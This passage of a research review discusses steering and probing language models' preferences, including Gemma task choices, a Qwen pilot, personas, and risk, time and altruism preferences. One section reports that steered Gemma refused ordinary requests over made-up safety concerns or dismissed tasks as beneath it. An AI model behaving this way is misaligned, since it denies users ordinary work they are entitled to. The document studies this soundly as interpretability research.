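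Ablating the direction removes most of the signal that generalises across topics, yet Gemma chooses as before. Unless later layers rebuild that signal, Gemma must be able to choose using topic-specific signals. Probes are most useful to auditors when they generalise, but the general signal seems to be the one Gemma can most easily choose without.

Gilg and colleagues describe the later directions as topic-specific confounds, which seems too harsh for the second one. They applied it to activations recorded under 20 prompts that gave Gemma different characters, and compared its scores with the utilities fitted to each character's choices. The median correlation was 0.55, against 0.58 for the original direction. If the second direction tracked only the topic, a mathematics problem would get the same score for every character, even when their preferences differed. The third direction's correlation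 was about 0.50 for characters with positive tastes, but only 0.16 under prompts that reverse the model's usual preferences. The researchers accept that changes of preference under a persona involve at least two directions.

The original direction also depends on which tasks the researchers use to find it. They repeated the procedure five times, each time leaving out one of the five collections of prompts. The utilities of the remaining tasks hardly changed, correlating with the original ones at 0.931 or better, but the direction changed more. Its cosine with the original was 0.959 without the harmful requests, but 0.705 without Alpaca's short instructions, which is an angle of about 45 degrees. The smaller training sets probably account for some of this. Even so, two quite different vectors can summarise nearly the same ranking of tasks, and pushing activations along one moves them only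 70% as far along the other.

Given these results, the paper claims only that at least one direction predicts and steers Gemma's preferences.

### Where Gemma stores its choice

If the choice doesn't depend on the preference direction, it must depend on something else in the activations. Activation patching gives a rough location. The researchers took 100 tasks with a wide range of utilities and showed Gemma all 4,950 pairs in both orders. They then ran the model on a pair in one order, replaced the activation at the end-of-turn token with the one recorded for the opposite order, and let the model answer. Replacing the activations at all layers at once flipped the answer in 56.9% of 9,611 orderings.

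Patching one layer at a time showed at which layers this information matters. The patch did almost nothing up to layer 24. The flip rate rose over layers 25 to 27, stayed above half from layer 28 to layer 34, and fell to nearly zero at layer 35. Gilg and colleagues infer, from evidence they call tentative, that Gemma has written its choice to the end-of-turn token by layer 28 and that later computation has finished using it by layer 35.

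The order of events fits the steering results. Steering works on the task tokens at layers 17 to 26, so it can influence the comparison before Gemma records the outcome at the end-of-turn token. After that, steering the task tokens is too late to change the outcome. Beyond layer 35, even replacing the whole end-of-turn vector has no effect, although the probe still predicts utilities well.

Gemma might store either a position ("the task in slot B") or a particular task ("write a poem") at the end-of-turn token. Simply reversing the order cannot distinguish between the two, so the researchers varied the prompt that received the patch, using 200 orderings.

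| What changed in the receiving prompt | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Only the order of the tasks | about 84% |
| The order, and the labels "Task A" and "Task B" became "Task 1" and "Task 2" | about 75% |
| Both tasks, replaced by unrelated ones | about 31% |

Changing the labels made little difference, so the stored signal is mostly not the letter of the answer. Replacing both tasks reduced the effect by more than half, to 31%. A preference for a particular task cannot explain the remaining flips, because that task had been replaced. The researchers attribute these flips to a stored position and the other 53 points to the identity of the preferred task.

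The 31% is better treated as an upper limit on the positional part, because an activation from another prompt may disrupt the model, and some of the resulting changes of answer would look like flips. Patching from a prompt with no choice in it would show how many, but none of the five conditions does this. The 84% is also well above the 56.9% of the main run, so the 200 orderings were presumably easier to flip than most. The three rates are more useful for comparison with each other than as estimates for Gemma in general.

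The patching results may also help explain why ablation at layer 32 had so little effect. The probe was trained on single-task prompts, where its score at the end-of-turn token can represent how much Gemma favours the task. A two-task prompt also has only one end-of-turn token, and a single score of how good a task is can't show which of the two is better. The model has to store something else there, such as a slot or a task's identity, and removing the preference direction may leave that information intact. This explanation is an inference from the two experiments, and it doesn't apply to the ablation at layer 23, where each task still has a separate representation on its own tokens.

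### A pilot on Qwen, and why it failed

Probes predicted utilities better on Qwen-3.5-122B than on Gemma, but Qwen hardly responded to steering. The correlation between predictions and utilities was 0.946 at the layer with Qwen's best probe and 0.874 at the layer where the researchers steered Gemma. Steering produced a swing of 0.06 on Qwen and 0.94 on Gemma.

The Qwen experiment was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks. If a single pair flipped completely from one option to the other, the swing would move by 0.1, so a swing of 0.06 is indistinguishable from zero. Ten pairs are still enough to detect an effect as large as Gemma's, so the pilot gives fair evidence that steering is much weaker on Qwen at the layers tested. It gives almost no evidence about whether a modest effect exists.

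The researchers raised the coefficient at layer 38 of Qwen from 0.05 to as much as 2.0, at which point the added vector is twice as long as a typical activation. That push was certainly large enough, but the swing stayed between 0.05 and 0.17, with no upward trend. Even with a coefficient of 0.05, Qwen also refused in 12 to 20% of trials, three to four times the usual rate for Gemma.

The choice of layers is a more serious weakness. The researchers tried six layers, each listed here with the Gemma layer at about the same relative depth.

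| Qwen layer | Depth | Swing | Gemma layer at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25% | −0.05 | 16 |
| 24 | 50% | +0.02 | 31 |
| 28 | 58% | +0.03 | 36 |
| 33 | 69% | +0.01 | 43 |
| 38 | 79% | +0.06 | 49 |
| 43 | 90% | 0.00 | 56 |

On Gemma, steering works from layer 17 to layer 26 and collapses above layer 35. The same relative depths on Qwen are roughly layers 13 to 20, and the pilot tested none of them. Four of its six layers lie at depths where steering also fails on Gemma, including layer 38, where the larger coefficients were tested. The paper does not make this comparison, and relative depth is only a rough guide. *Steering the Language Axis* found that the best layer for controlling output language varies across models and even across language pairs. Still, because the pilot skipped the most promising depths, it cannot show that the direction fails to steer Qwen. Testing a few of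 the skipped layers would be an easy way to find out.

Gilg and colleagues suggest a different cause, the model's mixture-of-experts design. In Gemma, every token passes through all the weights of each layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.5 122B has 256 experts and uses about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters for each token, according to vLLM's guide to running the model, *Qwen3.5 122B A10B*.

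Steering can interfere with this process. A router computes a score for each expert by multiplying the activation by a matrix R. Adding a steering vector v changes the scores from Rh to

R(h + v) = Rh + Rv,

so the push may send a token to different experts, which then process it differently. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, tested a remedy. They remove the part of v that the router responds to, so that Rv = 0 and the scores at that layer stay the same, and they correct for changes that build up at later routers. In a preliminary test on Mixtral, an older mixture-of-experts model, keeping the original routing restored much of the effect of four existing steering methods. Across six models, their own method raised average accuracy on a test of truthfulness from 41.0% to 58.6%, and the success rate of edits to stored facts from 16.8% to 96.3%.

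Marbut, Olson and Wheeler (2026), however, found that routing did not inhibit steering in three open mixture-of-experts models. Gilg and colleagues cite *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method that switches chosen experts on or off. Its results show that experts can be used to control a model, but not that ordinary steering must fail. None of these studies steered a model's preferences between tasks. An expert-related explanation is therefore possible for Qwen, but it has no direct support yet. Rerunning the pilot with the routing held fixed would test this explanation.

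Qwen also differs from Gemma in how later tokens get information from earlier ones. According to the vLLM guide, it uses gated delta networks, which carry earlier text forward in a compressed running state, whereas ordinary attention gives access to each earlier token separately. A smaller model in the same family has three such layers for every layer of ordinary attention, according to its developer. Steering on the tasks' tokens works only if the change reaches later tokens, so this difference could matter as much as the experts.

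The probe may also be at fault. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions that strongly affect later layers. This improved steering substantially, while median classification accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. An unrestricted probe can evidently get some of its accuracy from directions that barely affect later layers. Qwen's higher correlation with utility does not rule this out.

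### The same direction under other characters

In the experiments so far, Gemma made choices as its default helpful persona, which Gilg and colleagues call the Assistant. They also gave the model written descriptions of six other characters and measured each one's preferences separately. The characters are a mathematician, a slacker who avoids effort, a contrarian who wants whatever nobody else would pick, a strategist bent on influence, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and an evil character called Damien Kross who enjoys cruelty and dislikes constructive tasks. The researchers chose them from fifteen descriptions for their clearly different tastes.

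The evil character is the most useful test because its utilities correlate with the Assistant's at −0.146, so a probe that had only learned the Assistant's ranking should predict them with the wrong sign. When the Assistant's probe was applied to activations recorded while Gemma played the evil character, its predictions correlated with that character's utilities at +0.243. The researchers then trained a probe on each of the seven personas and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe predicted the other persona's utilities better than the correlation between the two personas' utilities would suggest. The activations therefore represent different characters' preferences partly in the same way.

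It is less clear how much is shared. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil character's utilities. The earlier report, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, applied its own probe to the same character and found a correlation of −0.16. The two studies used neighbouring layers, different tokens and different sets of tasks, but none of these differences should matter much according to the later paper's own checks. The sign changed despite such small differences, so the +0.243 result is fragile.

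The probes' predictions also still reflect much of the training character's preferences. Across the 30 combinations of training and test character that exclude the Assistant, the predictions correlated on average at 0.67 with the training character's utilities, but at only 0.43 with those of the character Gemma was playing. The probes' errors also leaned more towards the training character's preferences than the Assistant's. This counts against the popular idea that a single underlying agent resembling the Assistant plays all the characters, since the errors should then lean towards the Assistant's preferences.

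Steering transferred to the six personas much better than prediction did. The researchers repeated the two-task experiment under each persona, using the Assistant's direction at layer 23. The probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.05 to about 0.95 on average, a mean swing of 0.90, and the swing for individual personas ranged from 0.81 to 0.96. Steering along this direction can determine nearly all of the evil character's choices, even though the direction accounts for 6% of the variation in its preferences. Qwen showed the opposite gap, with better prediction than control.

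Steering a single task gave about half the swing, and it also supported the idea that positive steering saturates on harmless tasks under the Assistant. The evil character does not value such tasks highly, so positive steering should have more room to raise the probability of choosing them. For pairs of harmless tasks, it raised the probability of choosing the steered task above 0.7 under the evil character, compared with a maximum of about 0.5 under the Assistant.

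The average cosine similarity between probes trained on different personas is only 0.09. The researchers argue that probes with very different weights can still detect equivalent features, because activations vary far more along some directions than others. That is a reasonable argument about prediction, but steering adds the vector itself, so nearly perpendicular vectors are different interventions. The researchers steered only with the Assistant's direction, so we don't know whether the mathematician's or the slacker's would also control choices.

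A sceptic can explain many of these results without preferences, because the vector may only make Gemma comply more closely with the prompt that describes its character. In open-ended answers, positive steering strengthened whichever character Gemma was playing. The evil character became more evil and the contrarian more contrarian, while the Assistant did not become evil.

The two-task experiment is the best evidence against the idea that the vector increases compliance with the prompt. In it, the evil character chooses between a harmful task and a harmless one, and its prompt favours the harmful task. If the vector increased compliance with that prompt, a positive push should lead to the harmful task wherever the researchers applied it. But when they steered towards the harmless task, the evil character did that task, despite its prompt.

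Some of the researchers' other replies are weaker. They moved the character's description out of the turn containing the tasks and into an earlier message. Steering still moved the probability from 0.10 to 0.90, compared with 0.06 to 0.94 before, but the description was still in the conversation for the model to follow. They also point out that the original probe was trained without persona prompts, and accept that this is an argument about what is likely rather than evidence. Two of their points are stronger. The probe tracked Gemma's choices under the conflicting prompts about cheese and mathematics. It also transferred to characters trained into the weights of a Llama model, which had no persona prompt to follow.

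Compliance with the task is harder to rule out than compliance with the persona. If steering only made a task more salient, the model would still choose that task under every persona, which is what happened.

Gilg and colleagues have also narrowed their claim about personas. In an earlier abstract, they called the representation of preference "largely shared across personas". They now conclude that some preference information transfers across prompted personas, and that transfer to characters trained into the weights has limits. The weaker wording fits the prediction results, but the original wording would still be defensible for steering Gemma under prompted characters.

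### Effects on open-ended answers

Gilg and colleagues also steered Gemma while it answered open-ended requests, such as "tell me about yourself", and its whole manner changed. With negative steering, it became fearful and refused ordinary requests, citing made-up safety concerns. Without steering, it was cooperative. With positive steering, it asserted its own preferences and sometimes dismissed a task as beneath it. When it was asked to rate its willingness from 1 to 10, its answers ranged from 0 with the most negative steering to 12 with the most positive.

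These answers are evidence against the direction representing obedience, because the model stopped doing what the user had asked at both ends. They fit better with a general attitude towards the work, from dread to self-importance. The evidence is weaker than for task choice because it consists mainly of selected examples. A rating of 12 out of 10 also suggests that the model was no longer following the question closely. The earlier report found no strong effects in a small sample of answers to open-ended questions such as "how do you feel?".

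Steering along the direction also changes how readily Gemma refuses requests and raises ethical warnings. This is a serious side effect for anyone hoping to edit a preference for one kind of task. The two-task experiment gave little sign of it, because refusals stayed near their usual rate. But the researchers steered the two tasks in opposite directions, which may have cancelled much of the effect on Gemma's general attitude, and they recorded little besides which task it chose.

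## Steering attitudes to risk in gambles

Gambles are convenient for studying preferences because simple arithmetic shows what an agent indifferent to risk would choose, and experimenters can measure how far a model departs from that choice. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, tried to change how Gemma-2-9B, a smaller and older Gemma, trades safety against reward. They built three steering vectors, each in a different way. The two derived from the model's own answers about gambles changed its choices, while the one derived from words about risk had little effect.

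### A Markov chain of gambles

Every gamble used to build the vectors pays $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities vary. The three probabilities add up to 1, so each gamble is a point in a triangle whose corners represent a guaranteed $0, $50 or $100. Gemma chooses between two gambles. The researchers keep the chosen gamble, replace the other with one drawn at random from the triangle, shuffle the order and ask again, for 3,000 choices in all. The prompt contains no record of earlier rounds, so each step depends only on the gamble currently held, which makes the sequence a Markov chain.

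The chain spends more time at gambles the model likes, because they survive more challenges. Let π(z) measure how much the model likes gamble z. If the chain holds z and the challenger is z′, the Barker acceptance rule gives the probability of switching as

A(z′, z) = π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′)).

Suppose there were only two gambles, the favourite with π = 3 and the other with π = 1. In each round, the chain would leave the favourite with probability 1/4 and return to it with probability 3/4. Over a long run, departures and returns balance, so the chain spends three quarters of its time at the favourite (3/4 × 1/4 = 1/4 × 3/4), matching the 3 to 1 ratio of the π values. The same balance holds for every pair of gambles in the triangle, so the chain's long-run distribution is proportional to π. The rule is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model with log π(z) as the utility.

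The distribution shows how much Gemma likes each gamble overall, and attitude to risk is only part of that. A cautious agent and a reckless one would both put a certain $100 at the top and a certain $0 at the bottom. They would disagree about, for example, whether a certain $50 is better than an even chance of $100 or nothing.

### Three vectors for risk

To turn this map into a vector, Zhu and colleagues offered Gemma each gamble on its own, asked for one word on how much it appealed, and recorded the activations. They then fitted weights by Lasso regression, which minimises

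Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

Here yᵢ is the chain's estimate of how much the model likes gamble i, xᵢ is its activation vector for that gamble, and λ is 10. Unlike ridge regression, Lasso penalises the absolute size of the weights, which sets many to exactly zero. The chain vector is the vector of weights scaled to length 1.

The second vector uses the same gambles and activations but a different y. The researchers told Gemma that it had $100 and asked for the most it would pay to play each gamble. They treat the answer as a certainty equivalent, the sure sum that an agent values as much as the gamble. The word vector is instead the average difference between Gemma's activations for words such as "danger", "hazard" and "gamble" and its activations for words such as "safety", "guarantee" and "prudence".

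The vectors for the chain and the certainty equivalents should be similar if both measure the same taste for risk. The correlation between them was −0.63 at layer 1, 0.04 at layer 10, 0.48 at layer 25 and 0.64 at layer 41, so they point in similar directions only late in the network.

### Steering four classic choices

The test used four choices from research on human decisions. People tend to avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and to seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely.

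| Risky option | Sure option | Average result of the risky option | Usual human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning $4,000 | win $3,000 | +$3,200 | sure |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | win $5 | +$5 | risky |
| 80% chance of losing $4,000 | lose $3,000 | −$3,200 | risky |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | lose $5 | −$5 | sure |

In the first choice, an agent that cares only about the average takes the gamble, since $3,200 is more than $3,000. Now take an agent whose utility is the square root of the amount. It values the sure $3,000 at 54.8 and the gamble at 0.8 × 63.2 = 50.6, so it takes the sure money. Its certainty equivalent for the gamble is 50.6², or about $2,560. With a utility of xᵃ, the agent is indifferent when 0.8 × 4,000ᵃ = 3,000ᵃ, which gives a ≈ 0.78. Steering towards risk should therefore act like raising a above 0.78, and steering away from risk like lowering it.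 (*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fits power curves of this kind, among many others, to the choices of language models.)

Zhu and colleagues multiplied each vector by a factor between −900 and 900, added it at every token, and compared the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B". They measured steerability as the average shift towards the risky option across the four choices.

The chain and certainty-equivalent vectors moved choices in both directions and worked best at layer 39 of 42. The word vector had limited effect even at its best layer, 41. The paper plots the shifts without stating them as percentages, so readers can compare the vectors but can't estimate the effect precisely.

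The design leaves some doubt about what the steering changed. The researchers shuffled the order of the gambles in the chain but do not say they did the same for the four test choices, and their sample prompt lists the gamble as option A. A vector applied so close to the output might simply favour the letter "A". They did not use a random vector as a control, although the word vector, which has the same length, partly serves as one. They also picked each vector's best layer using the same four choices on which they report the effect.

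The attempt to repeat the result on Gemma-2-2B doesn't strengthen the evidence. That model chose the risky option with 100% probability in all four cases, and none of the vectors changed that probability. A model that always answered "A" would produce the same results if the gamble always came first.

### A concept of risk and a preference over it

The word vector distinguishes texts about danger from texts about safety. Cautious and reckless gamblers both need to recognise danger but respond to it differently, so strengthening the concept of danger needn't make a model bolder. It might even make the model more careful, since the risk words include "loss", "threat" and "accident", and the safe words include "gain".

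The other two vectors come from answers about how good a gamble is. Adding one of them plausibly makes the gamble more appealing, which would be enough to change the choice. This explanation, which is not in the paper, doesn't require a general taste for risk. One could test for such a taste by offering two gambles with the same average payoff but different spreads, so that greater appeal alone would not favour either.

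Later work supports the distinction between concept and preference. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built vectors in nine ways for four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured revealed preferences with two games in which the player can keep turning over cards or pumping up a balloon for more reward, at a growing risk of loss. They measured stated preferences with a personality questionnaire and a questionnaire on willingness to take specific risks. They counted an effect only if the average swing was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average for random vectors.

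| Source of the vector | Clear effects on choices | Median effect on choices | Main effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers or of personality | 0 of 40 tests | 0.4 to 0.7 | clear in 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | weak, with a median of 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | clear in 24 of 32 tests |

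The medians are measured in standard deviations of the random vectors' effects. Instructions seem to control both kinds of preference, but much of their effect on choices came from cues about quantity, such as "flip as many cards as possible". After the researchers removed twelve directions for such cues, the instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on choices, and the own-choice vectors kept 74%.

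An own-choice vector built from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. The vectors that best controlled a choice were therefore specific to the task, which is hard to reconcile with a single risk preference behind all of a model's gambles. Kocielnik and colleagues also combined choice vectors with questionnaire vectors pointing the opposite way. In 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model, the model's stated appetite for risk then moved in the opposite direction to its choices.

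The vector that Walsh and Barkett tested is also descriptive, since it distinguishes settled gains and losses from open ones. On wagers of 1 to 1,000 francs, it raised the average wager by about 7 francs at a strength of +50 and by about 12 at −50, and the median change was zero both times. If the vector really controlled risk-taking, reversing its sign should have reversed the effect.

### Ratings of real events and written text

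Zhu and colleagues also steered Gemma-2-9B while it rated the riskiness of 150 real events, such as bungee jumping or betting on horses, from 1 to 7. The chain vector again did best, but its lead varied greatly. Dividing the paper's t statistics by √150 gives each lead in standard deviations of the differences across events. Under positive steering, the chain vector led the word vector by 7.3 standard deviations and the certainty-equivalent vector by only 0.2. Under negative steering, it led them by 0.9 and 1.3, respectively.

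The word vector thus beat the certainty-equivalent vector under negative steering, and on Gemma-2-2B it did so in both directions. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that both answer-based vectors consistently outperformed the word vector in every domain. The result makes sense if the word vector represents a concept, because a riskiness rating describes a property of the event rather than what the model would choose.

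The most effective layers also differed between the two tasks.

| Vector | Best layer for choosing | Best layer for rating |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | 39 | 8 |
| Certainty equivalent | 39 | 28 |
| Word contrast | 41 | 2 |

Zhu and colleagues compare this to human psychology, where perception comes before decision. But the best layers for rating range from 2 to 28, which doesn't suggest one stage at which Gemma perceives risk. They also refit the vectors at each layer, so the chain vector that works best on ratings isn't the one that works best on choices. The method for making vectors carries over from choosing to rating, but the results do not show that a single internal quantity controls both.

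To test the effect on written text, the researchers steered Gemma's final layer while it completed sentences such as "I think cheating on an exam". Positive steering with the chain vector produced more phrases like "slightly risky" and "a minor offense", while negative steering produced more like "never right". This is some evidence of transfer, but it consists of word clouds and selected examples, and not all of the examples fit. Gemma called riding a motorcycle "absolutely amazing" under negative steering with the certainty-equivalent vector, which should make it cautious. Calling theft or cheating a minor offence is also a moral judgement, so the chain vector may change more than attitudes to risk.

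### Smoothness and side effects in investment choices

In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) compared steering with written instructions, which could easily replace steering if they had the same effect. Gemma-2-9B had to choose between a fund tracking the S&P 500 and US Treasury bonds. The researchers either strengthened one SAE feature labelled "avoidance and caution in various contexts" or told the model to be 10%, 20% or more risk-averse than usual. Both methods made the model more likely to choose the bonds, but the probability rose gradually with steering and in abrupt jumps with prompting. The jumps remained when the percentage in the prompt was raised by only a few points at a time, and they also appeared in GPT-5.5.

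Some of the smoothness is due to the design. Chen and colleagues measured how fast the log-odds of the choice change with the steering coefficient, and set the coefficient to

α = (target log-odds − baseline log-odds) / rate of change.

For example, raising a probability from 0.2 to 0.6 requires increasing the log-odds by 1.79. If each unit of α adds 0.02, the formula gives α ≈ 90. Equal steps on the steering scale therefore aim for equal steps in probability, whereas the percentages in the prompts weren't calibrated this way. Steering's advantage over prompting is still partly real, because a coefficient can take any value, unlike the wording of a prompt. Coefficients calibrated on one investment question also had nearly the same effect on two rewordings of it.

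The researchers then checked whether unrelated concepts also changed. They sorted 7,278 SAE features into 46 economic topics and compared their activity with and without an instruction to be 100% more risk-averse. Activity in the risk-aversion topic increased most, but the largest change in another topic was about half as big. They don't report the same breakdown for steering, so the claim that steering doesn't affect other concepts is based mainly on the fact that it directly changes one feature. That change could still have broad effects on later layers.

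Their behavioural test is more convincing. Gemma chose between projects worth $12 million and $7 million that carried the same risk, so risk aversion gave no reason to prefer the smaller one. Strong enough prompting made the model pick the smaller project anyway, but with steering it still chose correctly at every strength tested. The same happened with a factual question about bond prices and interest rates. These are only two questions, but they test selectivity directly, which Zhu and colleagues did not do.

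Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, found similar differences in Llama-3.3-70B. The model chose between a sure 50 tokens and an even chance of n tokens or nothing. An agent indifferent to risk would switch to the gamble at n = 100, and the unsteered model switched at about 125. Describing the model as "barely risky" had no effect, but "slightly risky" lowered the switching point to 20–25. Strengthening two risk-related SAE features lowered it to about 75, and strengthening them further lowered it to 65–70.

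A probe trained on the model's own choices gave finer control. Fan and colleagues placed the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens by searching for suitable coefficients, with an average error of about 2 tokens. This probe may also detect how good the offer is, because the model accepts the gamble mostly when n is large, and a probe trained to predict acceptance could learn to track n. Steering with it might then make the model treat a poor offer as a generous one.

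### Time preferences and newer models

In work on time preferences, a vector built from contrasting texts did change choices. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took the average difference between Qwen3-32B's activations on long-term and short-term answers to the same questions, such as "What position we want in 10 years" and "What we can deliver in the next 30 days". They then asked the model to choose between a sum now and a larger one later. With steering at layer 40, the model chose the later sum 36.3% of the time under negative steering and 80.4% under positive steering, compared with 54.7% without steering. Averaged over delays, the later sum had to be 8.34 times the immediate one for the model to choose it under negative steering, but only 1.12 times under positive steering. A random vector of the same length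 had smaller and less consistent effects.

The contrasting texts here are whole answers with different priorities, so they are closer to choices than lists of words are. The steering was also very strong, at 36 to 63% of the activation norm across the layers tested. Mráz and Shenk warn that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and preventive, so the vector may represent more than time. Moderate positive steering also improved the common sense of travel plans, while negative steering made it worse.

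Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller Qwen model in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. A probe read time preference best at layer 26, while steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. The strongest setting they report multiplied the odds of the model choosing the long-term option by about 3.4, which would raise a 50% chance to about 77%. Slightly stronger steering made the text worse.

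How well these results apply to the newest models is uncertain. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, which pays 10 tokens on average. GPT-4.1 valued this gamble at 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which they count as risk-neutral. They attribute the change to newer models calculating the average payoff, though Claude Opus 5 was an exception and more cautious. A vector that makes gambles more appealing might have little effect on a model that calculates first, or it might distort the calculation. We can't tell which from the steering experiments on gambles and investments, because in all of them the model answered without written reasoning.

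## Steering how much money a model gives away

The gambles in these experiments affect only the player's own payoff. To see how a model weighs its own payoff against someone else's, researchers use the Dictator Game from experimental economics. One player, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to give an anonymous second player, who has no say. Because the recipient can't reward or punish the dictator, *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller et al., 2025) treats any gift as a sign of generosity, fairness or concern for the other person. A purely selfish dictator would give nothing, but people give about 28% of the money on average.

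In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features that influence how much money Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gives away. A steering vector built from those features changed the model's choices in several economic games. The effect is large, but the vector might represent a preference for fairness, a role or a tendency to pick a few particular numbers instead of altruism.

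### A contrast of one word

The prompt describes Llama as a decision maker paired with another player. Llama must divide $100 between the two of them by answering with a whole number, x, the amount the other player receives. Zhang and colleagues then added either "generous" or "selfish" before "decision maker" and changed nothing else.

| Description of the model in the prompt | Average share given |
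|---|---|
| "a generous decision maker" | 49.1% |
| "a decision maker" | 46.4% |
| "a selfish decision maker" | 22.1% |

The word "generous" adds under 3 points and "selfish" removes 24, so the contrast is mostly between Llama's usual behaviour and a selfish character.

The researchers calculated the averages from token probabilities. They ran each prompt once, took the ten most likely next tokens, kept those that were numbers from 0 to 100, and averaged these numbers, weighted by probability. If "50" had a probability of 0.70, "0" had 0.20, "20" had 0.05 and a word had the remaining 0.05, the average would be (35 + 0 + 1) / 0.95, or about 38. This method removes sampling noise but doesn't show the reasons for the choice.

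Near-even splits are common in open models. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, fitted the choices of several such models with a utility function that penalises unequal payoffs. For gifts of up to half of $100, it is

U(x) = (100 − x) − β(100 − 2x),

where β is the weight on having more than the other player. Each extra dollar given changes U by 2β − 1. An agent with β above ½ therefore gives half, and one with β below ½ gives nothing. Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation*, found these two clusters in the same Llama model. Among 571 usable answers, 371 gave half and 200 gave nothing.

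A small push near the threshold can thus greatly change how much a model gives, and so can a change of wording. When Cook and colleagues presented the decision as a currency exchange, the models moved towards keeping the money.

### From 2,048 features to 655

To find the relevant features, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the activation at the last token of the selfish prompt from that of the generous prompt, at each layer. With δ for this difference and dᵢ for the direction of feature i, the feature's score is

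Aᵢ = δ · dᵢ.

They repeated this with eight variants of the pair, which changed the sum to $20, $70 or $128, replaced "generous" with "prosocial" or "selfish" with "egoistic", or reworded the request. They kept a feature only if it was active in at least one prompt of every pair and its score always had the same sign. They then ranked the remaining features by average absolute score and took the top 2,048, about 0.024% of all features in the 32 layers. The selected features were most common around layer 20.

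The score can be high for a feature whose activity hasn't changed, a weakness the paper does not discuss. Many feature directions overlap, because each layer has about 262,000 features but only 4,096 activation entries. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and only the first feature's activity changes, by 2. Then δ is (2, 0), and the features score 2 and 1.6. Replacing the second feature's activity later would have no effect despite its high score, because that activity hasn't changed.

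The researchers then sorted the features by the benchmarks that activate them. Three benchmarks require several steps of reasoning, including school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The other three call for quicker judgements, such as whether a film review is positive. With 30 questions from each, the researchers counted how many questions of each kind activated a feature and computed

D = (reasoning − quick) / (reasoning + quick).

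A feature active on 60 reasoning questions and 20 quick ones has D = 0.5. The top third of the ranking contains 328 features and the bottom third 327, 655 in total, so the ranking covers only about 980 features. The other thousand or so were presumably inactive on all 180 questions, which leaves D undefined.

### Replacing the features' activity

Zhang and colleagues next ran the generous prompt but replaced the activity of some features with their values from the selfish prompt.

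| Features replaced | Fall in average giving |
|---|---|
| Mostly active on reasoning questions | 10.3 points |
| Mostly active on quick judgements | 1.0 points |
| Random sample of the unsorted features | 0.6 points |

Replacing the first group closed 38% of the 27-point gap between the two prompts, even though the word "generous" was still in the prompt. The opposite replacement raised giving under the selfish prompt. Replacing the 655 sorted features together had nearly the same effect as replacing all 2,048.

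The random sample is in one way a demanding control, because its features had already passed the selection for generosity. But the researchers matched it to the reasoning features only in number. If the reasoning features change more between the two prompts, replacing them moves the activations further, which may explain some of their advantage.

The result doesn't show that Llama deliberates before it gives. The researchers say that their labels, "System 1" and "System 2", don't imply humanlike thinking. Mathematics problems may simply activate features for quantities, which are also useful for dividing $100.

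The words that the features promote support this. The logit lens multiplies a feature's direction by the model's output matrix to show which tokens the feature makes more likely. One reasoning feature at layer 30 promotes "0" and "zero", and another at layer 22 promotes "split" and "50". The researchers labelled features using a word list that counts "zero", "low" and "tiny" as self-interest and "half", "middle" and "50" as fairness. The labels refer to motives, but many of the listed words are just amounts. Replacing the features labelled self-interested or fair substantially changed how much the model gave, while replacing those linked to emotional words had little effect.

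### The same vector in other games

The steering vector needs no second prompt at the time of use. At each layer,

h → h + α Σᵢ Δfᵢ dᵢ,

where the sum runs over the sorted features from that layer and Δfᵢ is the feature's activity under the generous prompt minus its activity under the selfish one. At α = 1, the model receives the whole difference that the selected features registered between the two words. If the vectors for all layers are active together, the push may exceed that of the word itself, because the residual stream carries earlier additions forward. With the neutral prompt, positive steering moved Llama's gifts towards an equal split and negative steering moved them towards zero.

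Zhang and colleagues then applied the vector to other games without refitting it. In the Trust Game, an investor with $100 sends some of it to another player, who receives three times that amount and may return a portion. The share Llama sent rose from 16.4% to 43.2% with α = 1 and fell to 2.8% with α = −1. In the Public Goods Game, each of four players has $20, and every dollar contributed pays 50 cents to each of them, so a contributor loses 50 cents per dollar while the group gains a dollar. Positive steering raised contributions and negative steering lowered them.

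This is broad transfer, at least compared with the risk vectors of Kocielnik and colleagues, which barely worked in a second game. But all of these games ask for a number between zero and a budget, and in nearly all of them a larger number is more generous.

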